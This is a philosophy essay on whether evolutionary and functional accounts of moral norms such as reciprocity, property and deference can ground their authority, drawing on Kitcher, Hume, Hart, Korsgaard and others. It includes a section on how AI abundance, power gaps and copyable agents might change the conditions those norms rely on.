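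### Kitcher: repairing failures of altruism

Philip Kitcher rejected Wilson's attempt to derive basic moral principles from evolutionary history, but history plays a large part in his own theory. In *The Ethical Project* (2011) he describes ethics as a social technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account begins with our ancestors living in groups like those of chimpanzees and bonobos. Weaker animals did better when they cooperated but could not calculate the benefits, and selection gave them a fragile concern for one another. This concern often failed, and one animal would disregard another's wishes. Kitcher calls these lapses "altruism failures".

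Kitcher thinks rules made such failures less common. At first our ancestors obeyed commands, such as a mother's command to share, because they feared punishment. Later they internalized the commands, and groups met to agree on rules. Sterelny (2012), in *Morality's Dark Past*, explains Kitcher's defence of this technology by comparing it with fire. People have misused fire terribly, but nobody wants to go back to life without it.

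For Kitcher, a moral change is progress if it makes ethics serve its functions better, and moral truths are the norms that would survive an indefinitely long series of such changes. A realist, by contrast, would say that abolishing slavery was progress because people came to recognize a truth. Kitcher's kind of progress doesn't require an ideal endpoint, just as we can improve stoves without approaching a perfect stove. Sterelny reports a rough test, on which a change is progressive if well-informed people with no special interest in the matter would rather live after it than before it.

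Kitcher's account comes closer than Copp's or Wong's to finding authority in the past. But the function he finds there is remedying indifference to other people's needs, not helping a group survive. A chief who starved a minority so that his army could conquer more land might help his people multiply, but he would be causing an altruism failure.

### Sterelny and Fraser: facts about cooperation

A functional theory can also be a form of moral realism. Some rules would keep people cooperating and others would not, whatever anyone thinks of them. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, propose that such facts ground moral truths. On their view, a true maxim belongs to a "near-optimal" package of norms, one that would produce a great deal of cooperation and distribute the benefits well enough to keep it stable. They think a maxim against cruelty probably belongs to most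 such packages.

They use this account against the debunkers. If people can detect what supports cooperation, and benefit from detecting it, moral thinking may have evolved partly to track the moral facts. They suggest three ways this could happen. People enjoy seeing that their generosity pleases others. People also see how neighbours with different norms fare, and may learn to avoid the feuds that ruin other families. And groups with better norms tend to outlast their rivals. If cooperation had required different norms, we would probably have accepted different ones, so our moral beliefs are unlike the belief that Joyce's pill produces. Street could still ask how we know that moral facts are facts about cooperation.

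Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication of moral beliefs, which may be useful because they are partly right, though elites, superstition and the pressure to conform have distorted them. Ancient sky-watchers similarly knew enough to navigate and keep calendars, though they thought that the sun was a planet and the earth was not. Ruse thought morality works only while we fail to see through it. Sterelny and Fraser reply that people often understand what norms are for. Parents who ask a child what would happen if everyone did that are explaining a norm's function, and the child doesn't usually abandon the norm as a result.

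On their view, how people can cooperate in their present circumstances determines whether a maxim is true. Facts about the Pleistocene could at most explain why we are good or bad at recognizing true maxims.

### When functions conflict

Suppose a village of 100 households harvests 1,000 sacks of grain and shares them equally. Ten households offer to dig a canal if they can keep most of the extra grain. With the canal, these ten would have 50 sacks each and the other 90 would have 11 each. Every household would have more, but they would no longer be equal.

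Kitcher recognizes such conflicts. He thinks that the original function of ethics, preventing altruism failures, favours equal shares, but that ethics has since acquired other functions, and methods that increase a community's resources can make shares unequal. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues argue in *Deus Ex Machina* that we cannot decide which function should take priority by appealing to how well functions are served. Kitcher accepts that he also needs what he calls a normative stance, and he recommends one that returns to the original function. He argues that this stance is coherent and continuous with the ethics we have inherited.

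O'Connor and colleagues reply that coherence is easy to achieve, since plenty of harsh and simple codes are coherent. Continuity may be unavoidable, because nobody can invent an ethics from nothing, but that doesn't make it a virtue, just as having to start from our native language doesn't make it the best language. Kitcher's own examples of progress include the abolition of slavery and the expansion of women's rights. O'Connor and colleagues argue that these changes broke with existing practice in important ways, and that we would call them progress even if they had made our ethics less coherent. On their view, we approve of these changes because they fit the values we care about most.

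The original function is also uncertain. O'Connor and colleagues think that Kitcher's account is too narrow, because much cooperation benefits everyone involved and requires no altruism. Kitcher sometimes stretches "altruism failure" to include failing to develop one's own talents. They suggest that the function was social coordination more generally. Sterelny thinks that early cooperation depended on sympathy and trust, and that explicit norms came later, when some foragers fished while others hunted and they had to settle what each was owed. If the original function has special authority, it matters a good deal which of these accounts is right.

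Kitcher replies that philosophers can only act as midwives, proposing a stance and inviting anyone with a better one to join the conversation. This is a sensible description of how people should settle moral questions, but it seems to give up the claim that the history of ethics favours his answer. He also claims that once we see ethics as a technology, facts about how well it serves its functions can justify changes, and Hume's gap between facts and values is no longer mysterious. That works where everyone already agrees on the function, but the villagers deciding about the canal don't agree.

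Conflict is less of a problem for the other theories. Wong expects groups to rank cooperation and individual flourishing differently, and Sterelny and Fraser accept that there are trade-offs between the size of the benefits of cooperation and their distribution. Copp has more difficulty, because his theory needs a way to decide which code serves a society's needs best when different codes serve different needs better.

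### Whose cooperation, and on what terms?

Oppressive norms can also keep a society working. Sterelny raises this objection to Kitcher, asking who benefited from the norms of the last 10,000 years. After farming began, wealth became easier to inherit and societies became much less equal. The archaeological record suggests that inequality often appeared long before states could enforce it, sometimes centuries before. People who got little in return still took part in large collective projects, including, Sterelny thinks, Stonehenge.

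Sterelny suggests several reasons why they might have gone on cooperating. The alternatives may have been worse, or their group may have needed unity against its enemies. Farmers of middling wealth may have sided with the rich because the same norms protected their own land. He suspects that ideology mattered as well, since early states spent heavily on religions that credited rulers with a special connection to the gods, and so many rulers are unlikely to have wasted their money. If he is right, the norm of deference to superiors served a social function by getting people to accept a bad bargain.

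Kitcher regards such norms as distortions of ethics' core function. He can point out that slavery fails his test, because well-informed people with nothing to gain from slavery would not choose to live with it. Sterelny replies that Kitcher's examples of progress are real improvements, but that they coincided with great economic and social changes, so better reasoning may not have caused them. They may also not be typical. Sterelny concludes that Kitcher's defence rests on his hopes for what ethics could become, but admits that his own picture of the past is too dark.

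In their later article, Sterelny and Fraser call some actual norms "levers for exploitation and injustice". On their account, these norms are not moral truths because a near-optimal package shares benefits "appropriately". They link appropriate sharing to stability because people have a stake in a fair system even if they would rather belong to an elite. But Sterelny's own history describes unequal societies that lasted for centuries, so stability alone would not rule out exploitative norms. Ruling them out therefore depends on what "appropriately" means. If it means "fairly", the theory relies on a moral idea that it was meant to explain.

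Copp answers more directly that a society cannot meet its own needs unless it enables its members to meet theirs, so a code that leaves some of them destitute does badly. His test is also comparative, so a slave society's stability is not enough to justify its code if the society would do better without slavery. But suppose that slave owners fed and housed their slaves adequately, and that historians found the society would have been slightly poorer without slavery. Few people would think that the wrongness of slavery depended on that finding. Copp could reply that people need more than food and shelter, and that slaves are members whose need to direct their own lives counts too. His theory then depends heavily on which needs count.

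Wong can exclude such a code because it destroys the self-esteem and effective agency of the people at the bottom. The role he gives to the group is harder to defend. The reviewer imagines a few Confucian families in an individualistic society. The society's norms seem to make the families' values mistaken, but Wong can say that the families also belong to the Confucian tradition, whose norms support those values. This leaves the families with two conflicting sets of norms and no account of which applies. A group may also have accepted its norms under coercion, and the reviewer thinks Wong needs to say more about when acceptance counts.

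### Why should society's needs bind anyone?

Suppose a woman moves away owing her neighbour a favour. She agrees that societies need people to return favours, but her society will survive if she doesn't return this one. She asks why its needs should matter to her.

Copp thinks her question could mean two different things. If she wants to know why she morally ought to return the favour, he has already answered that morality is authoritative because it is a system of rules that enables people to live together in thriving communities. He thinks it is a mistake to look for anything more. If she wants to know whether it is rational for her to be moral, she is asking how moral norms are related to norms of rationality. Copp says morality's authority does not depend on the answer, just as rationality's authority does not depend on whether moral people would always be rational.

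He describes this statement as dogmatic and oversimplified, and his comparison with etiquette shows the difficulty. Someone can accept that wearing a hat indoors is rude and still ask why she should care about being rude. Copp can say that a society could manage without rules about hats but not without a moral code. This explains why morality is more important than etiquette to the society, but not obviously why it is more important to her.

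Wong concedes that reason does not require each individual to act on moral reasons. He requires only that human beings in general be able to do so, because morality could not function otherwise. He adds that commitment to morality is part of some kinds of flourishing life, but not all. The woman may well have such a life, but he does not claim that she must.

Kitcher doubts that any real person poses the challenge to morality's authority. He discusses Thrasymachus, a character in Plato's *Republic* who scorns conventional justice, and Hume's "sensible knave", who follows the rules except when he can profit by breaking them. Kitcher thinks that people who raise these figures usually feel the pull of morality themselves and want reassurance. O'Connor and colleagues reply that the knave won't care if we call him inhuman, and that the people who want reassurance still haven't been given any.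 Similarly, we can't help expecting the future to resemble the past, but that doesn't answer Hume's question about what justifies the expectation.

Sterelny and Fraser call our commitment to moral norms "ballistic", a word they borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We don't decide each time whether to feel guilty, and guilt moves us even when we would rather it didn't. Selection gave us this inflexible response because following moral norms was usually in our interests. They say that if moral authority is anything, it is this commitment. The woman will probably return the favour, and if she doesn't, she will probably feel bad about it. Someone who felt nothing would not be mistaken about her own motives, but the maxim she ignored would still be true.

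O'Connor and colleagues think we should stop looking for a special backing for our values. We can tell the woman that her neighbour went to trouble for her and now needs help. If she is unmoved, we can call her ungrateful or unfair, but we can't show that she has misunderstood what ethics is. Functional explanations then have a more modest use, because they can strengthen our commitment to a norm by showing what it does for people we already care about.

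### Excluding codes without choosing one

Even this modest use is enough to reject some codes. A code with no norm of reciprocity requires more altruism than most people have. A code that forbade lasting ties between children and the adults who raise them would probably damage the children's ability to run their own lives. These objections have some force for anyone who wants people to live together and to flourish, and they don't depend on how the norms arose.

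A norm's social function does less to justify its details. Any village needs some rule about who keeps what, but the rule's function does not require it to favor the first holder. Once people have planned their lives around one rule, its general use gives them a reason to follow it, and Sterelny and Fraser point out that this is true even of badly chosen rules. Similarly, a village may need someone to settle disputes, and so some deference to whoever does it, but it does not follow that this person must be a hereditary chief or may take a share of everyone's harvest.

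Wong describes what remains as a "bounded plurality" of justified moralities. A universalist could object that there is a single morality whose principles require different things in different circumstances. Wong answers that some of the differences are in priorities. For example, two societies could be equally rich and peaceful, but one expects adult children to live near their parents and support them, while the other expects them to make their own way. If people in both cooperate and flourish equally, a functional standard gives neither society a reason to adopt the other's code.

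## What happens when the conditions behind a norm change?

In a village without pensions, a norm that adult children must support their parents keeps old people fed. If the government starts paying pensions, old people depend on the norm less, and anyone who accepted it only for this effect has less reason to follow it. Every theory that justifies norms by their effects has this consequence, because those effects depend on conditions that can change.

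### Hume's circumstances of justice

Hume worked out an answer for justice, by which he mainly meant respecting property and keeping promises. In *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*, he says that justice is one of the virtues we approve of only because of an artifice that arises from "the circumstances and necessities of mankind". He describes these circumstances in *Of the origin of justice and property*. People are selfish, and generous mainly to their families and friends. The goods they want are scarce and easy to take. Nobody can steal your peace of mind, and a man who injures you doesn't gain your health, but a thief can carry off your grain and eat it. People can live together if they leave each other's goods alone.

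In a later work, *Of Justice*, Hume tests this account by imagining different circumstances. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would have invented property, because a person who lost an apple could reach for another. People leave air unowned for this reason, and in some places where land was plentiful and water scarce, they have owned the water but not the land. If everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, they would not need boundaries between their fields either.

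Extreme hardship has the same result. A shipwrecked sailor may grab whatever will keep him afloat, and a good man stranded among violent thieves may pick up any sword, whoever owns it. Hume concludes that making justice useless would "suspend its obligation upon mankind".

Moderate scarcity, limited generosity and rough equality of power are among what philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret harming them. He thinks that "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

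In the model of possession described earlier, respect for prior possession can sustain itself between near equals, but not when one side nearly always wins. The resource was worth 4 and an injury −10, so a newcomer with a chance w of winning can expect 4w − 10(1 − w) from attacking a holder who fights back. He can expect a net loss at even odds, but a net gain once w exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, the newcomer can expect 2.6 from a fight and the holder −8.6, so the holder does best to give way.

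It does not follow that the stronger side may take what it likes, and most people would think that weakness calls for more protection. Hume's own examples make his conclusion harder to accept. He says that we stand in this relation to animals, and that Europeans' superiority tempted them to imagine they stood in it to the peoples they called barbarous, whom they treated without justice or even humanity. He seems to think they misjudged the gap. But if it had been as large as they imagined, his theory would condemn only their cruelty, not their taking of land. A defender could say that Hume is only explaining when rules of property arise, but Hume also says that their usefulness is the sole source of their "merit and moral obligation".

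### Hart's minimum content

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a similar approach in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He asked what rules a society must have if its members want to survive, and based his answer on five obvious facts about human beings and their world. He called the resulting rules the "minimum content of natural law".

| Fact | What it gives people a reason to have | A change that would remove the reason |
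|---|---|---|
| People can easily hurt each other | Limits on violence | Bodies that nobody can injure |
| No one is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long | Mutual restraint and compromise | A few people with far greater strength and less need of sleep |
| People are neither angels nor devils | Rules against harming others | Angels would not need the rules, and devils would not keep them |
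| Food and shelter are scarce and take work | Property, exchange and promises | Food from the air, or crops that grow without limit |
| People are short-sighted and give in to temptation | Organized punishment | People who always saw and followed their long-term interests |

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, who could extract their food from the air. For them, rules against violence and theft would lose the special status they have for us. He called such rules a "natural necessity", meaning that we need them as long as we and our world stay roughly the same.

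Hart also distinguishes facts that give people a *reason* to have a rule from facts that merely *cause* them to have one. Suppose psychologists found that people develop a moral code only if their parents feed them in a certain way as infants. The feeding would help to cause the code without being a reason for having it. Scarcity is a reason for having property rules, because people who want to eat can see how the rules help them do so. People can therefore still feel bound by a norm that has lost its justification, since scarcity may end while upbringing and evolved feelings go on producing the same sense of duty.

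### Norms that outlast their use

Biologists speak of "mismatch" when a trait was useful in the conditions that produced it but is not useful now. The standard example is the human taste for sugar. Sweet foods were rare and full of energy when our ancestors foraged, so a craving for them was useful. In a city full of cheap sweets, the same craving leads to obesity and diabetes. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that some moral norms are similar "hangovers" from the conditions in which human moral psychology evolved.

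Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call moral rules that restrict people's liberty without justification "surplus moral constraints". Their examples include prohibitions on lending money at interest, interracial marriage and homosexuality. Repealing a law may not remove such a constraint, because people also enforce it on themselves. A gay man who believes that homosexuality is sinful may never let himself have a partner, even if nobody would punish or criticize him for having one.

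Surplus constraints can have explanations other than outdated usefulness. Buchanan and Powell suggest that the biblical rule against cooking a young goat in its mother's milk kept people away from the rituals of a rival religion. Other apparently pointless rules may train people to obey, as parade-ground drill trains soldiers. These rules may have been useful without ever being morally valid. Buchanan and Powell think invalid norms are often adaptive and valid ones often maladaptive. If they are right, a norm that no longer helps anyone survive may still be valid, because its usefulness for survival was not what made it valid.

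We need moral judgment as well as history to identify surplus constraints, and Buchanan and Powell openly rely on a liberal view of morality. Some conservatives object that old norms may be useful in ways nobody has noticed, so abandoning them is reckless. Buchanan and Powell reject this as a general argument against reform, but their explanation of the rule about goats shows that a norm's usefulness can be far from obvious.

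Conditions also affect how far people extend moral concern. Some species of water flea grow armour only if they detect predators' chemicals in the water while they are developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. Buchanan and Powell propose that hostility to outsiders is similarly conditional, developing when people detect signs that outsiders threaten them with violence, disease or competition for resources. In safer conditions, it would deprive them of trading partners, marriages and allies. Buchanan and Powell admit that inferences about early human societies are difficult, but they point to evidence of long-distance trade in the Pleistocene as a sign that our ancestors sometimes gained by dealing with outsiders.

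On one view, inclusive morality is a "luxury good". It is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions of the past, and it can erode if those conditions return or if people wrongly believe they have. Leaders may benefit from spreading that belief.

Sauer (2019) describes the suspicion that real moral progress may be beyond us because the environment reformers want is so unlike the one we evolved in. The water-flea model makes progress seem possible but fragile. However, a norm can need favourable conditions to be popular without needing them to be justified. If people tend to despise foreigners when frightened, it doesn't follow that foreigners then deserve to be despised.

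### What AI could change

The philosopher John Danaher has called for a systematic study of how values may change, which he calls "axiological futurism". Hume's and Hart's conditions are a good place to start, because AI could alter several of them.

If AI systems and robots made food, medicine and advice almost free, property in these things would matter less on Hume's account. Software already lacks one feature that he thought made possessions a cause of conflict, because copying a program doesn't take it from its owner. But land, electricity and the machines themselves would still be scarce, and rules about who controls them could matter more than before. Property would shift to whatever was scarce, as it did in places where people owned water but not land.

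Abundance would also have to reach everyone, because people without access to the goods would still face scarcity. Hume thought the authorities could rightly open granaries without the owners' consent, even in emergencies less severe than famine. His argument suggests that the duty to respect the owners' property would weaken if a few people controlled the machines and others went hungry.

AI could also reduce the power that people have over one another. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. Hart warns that a centralized state can oppress "numbers with whose support it can dispense". If machines did most of the work and the policing, rulers might be able to do without nearly everyone's support. Hart also observes that a society can survive while protecting only some of its members. Slave owners often scrupulously respected one another's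 claims while giving their slaves no protection.

AI systems might become so powerful that no human could resist them. Humans would then be like the weak creatures Hume describes, who have a claim to gentle treatment but not to property. The model of possession gives a similar result, since a rule of letting others keep what they hold is unstable when one side nearly always wins. Deference would become more prudent, since someone with no chance of winning a fight can expect only injury. That is a good reason to give way, but it does not show that the stronger side has any right to obedience.

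Reciprocity can sustain cooperation only when people are likely enough to meet again. With the payoffs used earlier, the chance of another encounter must be at least 1/2. Cooperation holds easily at 0.9. At 0.3, the expected total payoff is about 4.3 for helping and 5.4 for refusing, so cooperation fails. An AI agent created for a single transaction and then deleted may have no further encounters.

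Agents that can be copied raise a different problem. Hart notes that our social, moral and legal life depends on our being able to recognize one another as the same individuals over long periods. Suppose that a cheat's victim recognizes him at each later encounter with probability q, and otherwise takes him for a newcomer and helps him. Someone who always refuses to help can then expect

T + (d/(1 − d)) × (qP + (1 − q)T),

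where d is the chance of another encounter, T is the payoff from accepting help and giving none, and P is the payoff when neither helps. Setting this against the value of helping, R/(1 − d), gives the condition for cooperation to last:

dq ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With our payoffs, helping is worth at least as much as refusing only if the chance of meeting again, d, multiplied by the chance of recognition is at least 1/2. If d is 0.9 but victims recognize the cheat only half the time, the product is 0.45, and refusing is worth 32 while helping is worth 30. An agent that could return under a new name, or send a new copy of itself, would therefore weaken reciprocity even among frequent traders.

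Copying could also have the opposite effect. If everyone treated all copies of a system as a single agent, thousands of people could stop trusting every copy after one cheated. The system would almost certainly meet the victims' friends, even if that particular copy never did.

People may also keep applying old norms to AI systems when the reasons for those norms no longer hold. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, examine how far the norms of human relationships carry over to AI systems that act as tutors, assistants or companions. They distinguish four functions of relationships: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. People expect different combinations of these in different relationships. Friends, for example, usually help each other without keeping count, whereas a shopkeeper and a customer expect an exchange.

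AI systems probably lack conscious experience and do not tire, so some of these expectations fit them badly. If a neighbour spends an evening teaching you algebra, you owe her something, partly because she gave up her evening. A chatbot gives up nothing comparable, though you may still feel grateful to it. Earp and colleagues also point out that the company providing the chatbot mediates the relationship, so a user who tries to return the chatbot's favour may be benefiting the company instead. They warn that unrealistic expectations could spill over into human relationships. For example, someone used to a companion that never needs help might come to resent a friend for needing it.

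Earp and colleagues think the four functions are probably universal, although societies fulfil them in different ways. They stress that their model describes the norms people hold and does not establish whether those norms are desirable. It can predict that someone will feel indebted to a chatbot, but not whether she actually owes it anything.

### Norms that never depended on these conditions

Some norms may not depend on scarcity, equality or repeated encounters. Hume thought the laws of humanity would forbid us to mistreat creatures who could never retaliate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many people may believe they should relieve the suffering of distant strangers partly because they have grasped that pointless suffering is bad. If so, a tyrant with an army of machines has as much reason to avoid cruelty as anyone else.

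The norm against cruelty depends on its potential victims being able to suffer, since nobody can be cruel to something that cannot. Victims who lost that capacity would no longer need the norm's protection, whereas losing the power to retaliate would make them need it more. Hart's land crabs would have no use for a rule against stabbing, but only because stabbing would not harm them. It would not follow that stabbing is permissible when the victims are too weak to stab back.

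It is harder to tell whether a universal norm depends on conditions that may lapse. We can follow Hume and imagine the conditions away, then ask whether the duty still seems to hold. Most of us would still condemn torturing a helpless creature. But a norm that no longer fits our conditions would probably pass this test too, because our feelings formed under the old ones, just as sugar still tastes sweet to someone who has already eaten too much of it.

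Psychologists distinguish moral from conventional rules partly by whether people think an act would be wrong even if the local rules allowed it. People tend to think this about hurting someone. Many would say the same about theft, but the duty not to steal could still depend on scarcity, so we may not be able to tell from this distinction whether a norm depends on conditions that could change.

The historical evidence is also hard to interpret. Hart cites a scene from *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck says that a steamboat accident hurt no one, then adds that it killed a black man. Aunt Sally calls this lucky because "sometimes people do get hurt". Norms against harm have often protected only those with the power to insist on them, but how people have applied these norms doesn't settle whom they ought to protect.

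A better test is to ask which of the reasons for a norm depend on the condition that might lapse. Returning a favour so that your neighbour will help you again makes sense only if you expect to need her help again, but returning it because she gave something up for you makes sense even if you are about to move away for good. Part of the norm therefore still holds when people no longer expect to meet again, although debunkers would question our sense that her sacrifice matters.

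Respect for possession likewise depends only partly on scarcity. If houses became as plentiful as air, a family that lost its home could easily get another, but it would still have lost the place where its children grew up. Parents' special concern for their children also has a reason independent of scarcity, if Wong is right that children develop a stable identity through close ties with the people who raise them. That reason would weaken only if children came to develop differently.

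Deference probably depends on conditions more than the other three norms do. The firefighters in the earlier example had reason to obey their commander only because obeying helped them get out alive. If a machine could direct them better, they would have the same reason to follow it, but only as long as it remained the better guide.

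## Can reflective endorsement restore a norm's authority?

A firefighter who learns that she obeys her commander because obedience saves lives will probably go on obeying him. A villager who learns that his chief's grandfather invented the sacred duty of obedience to collect more grain may become less willing to hand over his share. Several philosophers think we learn more about a norm's authority from these reactions than from whether evolution tracks moral truth. On their view, a norm has authority if we still accept it after full and informed reflection, including on where it came from. This continued acceptance is called reflective endorsement.

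As a procedure, it has three steps:

1. Learn where the norm came from and what it does, including who gains and who loses by it.
2. Imagine living by it, and imagine living without it.
3. See whether you still accept it.

Philosophers differ over the standard to use at the third step, and over what a norm gains by passing.

### Does the moral sense approve of itself?

Hume thought that moral judgments express the approval or disapproval we feel when we set our own interests aside and consider someone's character through sympathy with the people around her. In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) reads him as offering a test for any faculty of judgment, in which we turn the faculty on itself and see whether its verdict is favourable. Hume thought that the understanding fails this test, because the more closely we examine whether our reasoning is likely to lead us to the truth, the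 less we believe its results. But he thought that the moral sense passes, because it approves of sympathy, from which it arises, and finds "nothing but what is great and good in its rise and origin".

Hume traces morality back only as far as sympathy, which is easy to admire. It is harder to admire natural selection, because it works through some creatures dying without offspring. A modern follower of Hume could say that we may approve of a mother's love without approving of the process that produced it, but she would then give up part of what reassured Hume, which was that we could approve of the source of our moral sentiments as well.

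A moral sense that approved of malice might also approve of itself. Francis Hutcheson, from whom Hume probably took the idea of the test, considered a similar objection. He replied that we can judge the moral sense by its own standards, by those of benevolence or by those of self-interest, but that we can't ask whether something is good without using any of our standards. Hume therefore also asked whether virtue serves our interests. He argued that we enjoy being liked, and that kind desires are pleasant to have and as satisfying to fulfil as selfish ones. Malicious people would probably do worse on the test of self-interest, at least if they had to live with one another.

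Korsgaard uses the case of a lawyer to show a problem with Hume's version. The lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. Nobody else knows about it. The lawyer would disapprove of herself for destroying the will, but she has read Hume and knows that we disapprove of unjust acts because they usually damage a system of justice that everyone needs. This act would do no damage. She may still feel the disapproval, but she now thinks it has no basis here, and she would cure herself of it if she could. She can be glad that people in general have a sense of justice and still see no reason to obey her own in this case.

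### Values as a place to live

Bernard Williams proposed a different standard in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought that scientists might come to agree because they were all discovering what the world is like, but he did not expect this to explain agreement in ethics. He suggested that we think of a society's values as a place people built without planning to and now live in, and ask whether human beings flourish there. Korsgaard adds that a society is probably suffering from its values if many of its girls wish they had been born boys, or if people often kill themselves because they feel worthless.

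This describes some changes of value well. People who rejected the old ideals of masculinity and femininity mostly stopped talking in those terms because they thought the ideals stunted people, not because they found them false.

Williams also hoped that an ethical outlook could be transparent, meaning that it would not depend on people misunderstanding how it works. Morality as Ruse describes it, a useful illusion, is not transparent in this sense. Even if Ruse is right that people would go on behaving morally after learning the truth, someone who can't shake off a feeling he now regards as a trick has not endorsed it.

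### From explanation to obligation

Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, wrote that politicians invented virtue to keep their human cattle in line. Korsgaard objects that we would lose our commitment to morality if we believed this account, even if it is a reasonable explanation.

In the longer version of her lectures, published in 1996, Korsgaard imagines an evolutionary theory on which right actions are those that preserve the species, and selection gave us powerful instincts to perform them. Such a theory could explain perfectly why people make sacrifices. But if morality requires you to give up your life or hurt someone you love, the theory doesn't explain why preserving the species should matter more than your happiness or theirs. An observer could use the theory to explain why you feel that you must do it, but it doesn't help you decide whether to.

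Korsgaard's own answer begins with the ability to ask that question. She thinks other animals simply act on their desires, but a human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Answering takes a principle, and the principle a person uses expresses her idea of who she is. Korsgaard calls this idea a "practical identity", a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being someone's friend, a doctor or a member of a religion. Her obligations come from what that identity forbids. A doctor who says she couldn't live with herself if she betrayed a patient is describing an obligation of this kind.

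On this account, an evolved sense of duty is an impulse like any other, neither privileged nor discredited by its origin, and the agent has to decide whether to act on it. Korsgaard also applies the test to particular motives rather than general dispositions. The lawyer has to decide what to do about this will, and knowing that a sense of justice is a good thing to have doesn't help her much.

### Endorsement as the measure of truth

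Hume and Williams use reflection to find out whether morality is good for us, while Street uses it to say what makes an evaluative judgment true. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, Street (2010) defines constructivism by the standpoint of someone who already values things, rather than by a procedure for reaching agreement, as many philosophers had. In a passage that Schwartz and Velasco (2019) quote, she says that a true normative claim is one "entailed from within the practical point of view".

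Street thinks a person can be mistaken about any one of his values, if it would not survive scrutiny in light of the others, but that there is no further standard by which all of them together could be mistaken. She traces this back to the beginning of life. Before there were living things, nothing was valuable. Then creatures began to value things, and those that valued certain things survived.

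### Origins that strengthen a norm

Learning a norm's origin can also leave people more confident in it. Philosophers call an account that does this a vindicatory genealogy. Edward Craig offered one for the concept of knowledge in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). He imagined people who depend on one another for information and so need to identify reliable informants, and argued that our concept of knowledge grew out of that need. This story gives us no reason to stop using the concept and may help us see why we need it.

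Williams did the same for truthfulness in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). In a small group with no writing, a woman up a tree can see a predator that the others can't, and everyone gains if people in her position look carefully and report honestly. But each of them will sometimes gain by lying. If they valued honesty only for its usefulness, they would lie on those occasions, and nobody could rely on them. So honesty is useful to the group only if people value it for its own sake. Williams thought they could do this while knowing why it was useful, provided that honesty also made sense to them in terms of other things they valued, such as being trustworthy.

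Matthieu Queloz, who develops this method in *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021), calls a practice's function "self-effacing" when the practice is useful only because the people who engage in it are not thinking of its usefulness. On Van Schaik and Burkart's account, duty has this kind of function, since the foragers who really wanted to help did better than those who calculated. On this view, the story about reputation explains why calculation would have been a poor substitute for gratitude, so it does not show that gratitude is disguised calculation.

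Craig's and Williams's genealogies describe imaginary societies. They show that people with our needs would have good use for a concept or a norm, but the real history may have been uglier. A genealogy also vindicates a norm only for people who have the need it meets. Chiefs need obedient subjects, so an account of how a norm of obedience met that need would vindicate the norm only for chiefs.

### Two norms put to the test

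A woman whose neighbour once sat up all night with her sick child might first learn that returning favours benefits people who meet often, and that selection or custom then made it feel like a duty. Nobody has deceived her, and both sides of the exchange have gained.

At the second step, she has to imagine losing the norm in two ways. If she alone dropped it, she would save some trouble, but her neighbours would gradually stop helping her. If everyone dropped it, she would have to buy help or do without. She might also imagine everyone returning favours only when it benefited them, so that only people who expected to need a lift themselves would drive her to hospital.

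At the third step, she will probably still accept the norm, even when she is about to move away for good, because her neighbour will still have lost a night's sleep for her. She differs from the lawyer, whose disapproval depended on effects that were missing in her own case.

But reflection changes the norm. A town official who owes his job to a builder's support may feel the same gratitude when the builder bids for a contract. If he takes the taxpayers' point of view, he will see that he should repay the builder some other way.

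A subject examining his duty to obey his chief learns at the first step that giving way to stronger people prevented injuries, and that later rulers, who lived on what others produced, used religion to promote obedience. If he obeyed partly because he believed the gods favoured his chief, he may already have lost one of his reasons to obey.

The result of the second step depends on who is imagining. A chief who pictures life without deference sees himself hauling his own grain, while his subject may see a better-fed family, or endless feuds with nobody to settle them. Their roles are also more fixed than the woman's, since she could need help this year and give it next year, but few subjects ever become chiefs.

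Some subjects would endorse the norm anyway. In his later political writings, Williams suggested that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if the same power produced the acceptance. This principle is hard to apply strictly, since parents also shape what their children accept, but it clearly covers a subject who learned his duty from the chief's own priests.

Deference to people who guide others well is more likely to pass the test of reflective endorsement. The firefighter can endorse her obedience, and an adult can endorse having had to hold her father's hand beside a busy road. Korsgaard explains why a superior's power is not enough to give him authority. Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign's authority rests on irresistible power to punish, and she replies that a crime I got away with would then be no crime. Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist, said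 a ruler must also have a just claim to our obedience, because he has done us great good, looks after us better than we could ourselves, or has our agreement. Korsgaard objects that these grounds work only if we already ought to be grateful, follow wise guidance and keep our word. If she is right, the part of deference that passes the test depends on other norms, including the norm of returning favours.

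### The mind that reflects

Street objects that when realists rely on reflection, they only test some evolved values against others. The same objection seems to apply to the woman who endorses returning favours.

Korsgaard (2010) suggests an even less flattering origin for reflection itself, speculating that moral motivation may have begun when our ancestors internalized the instincts that govern dominance. In her earlier lectures, she wrote that the acting self concedes to the thinking self a right to govern. If she is right about the origin, this inner obedience may descend from the submission of weaker animals to stronger ones, and the subject who rejects his chief is using an ability that began as deference.

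Mihailov (2015) disputes this in *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, arguing that there isn't even a minimal normative element in how and when dominance inhibits behaviour. An animal that leaves food alone while a stronger one is watching may just be afraid, and fear doesn't require any thought about what it ought to do.

Even if Korsgaard is right about the history, Hutcheson's reply gives us a good reason to go on reflecting, because we have no other standards to use. But it doesn't help a realist who wants to know whether reflection leads to truths independent of us, since having no other standards doesn't make ours accurate.

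### Consistent, contented and harmed

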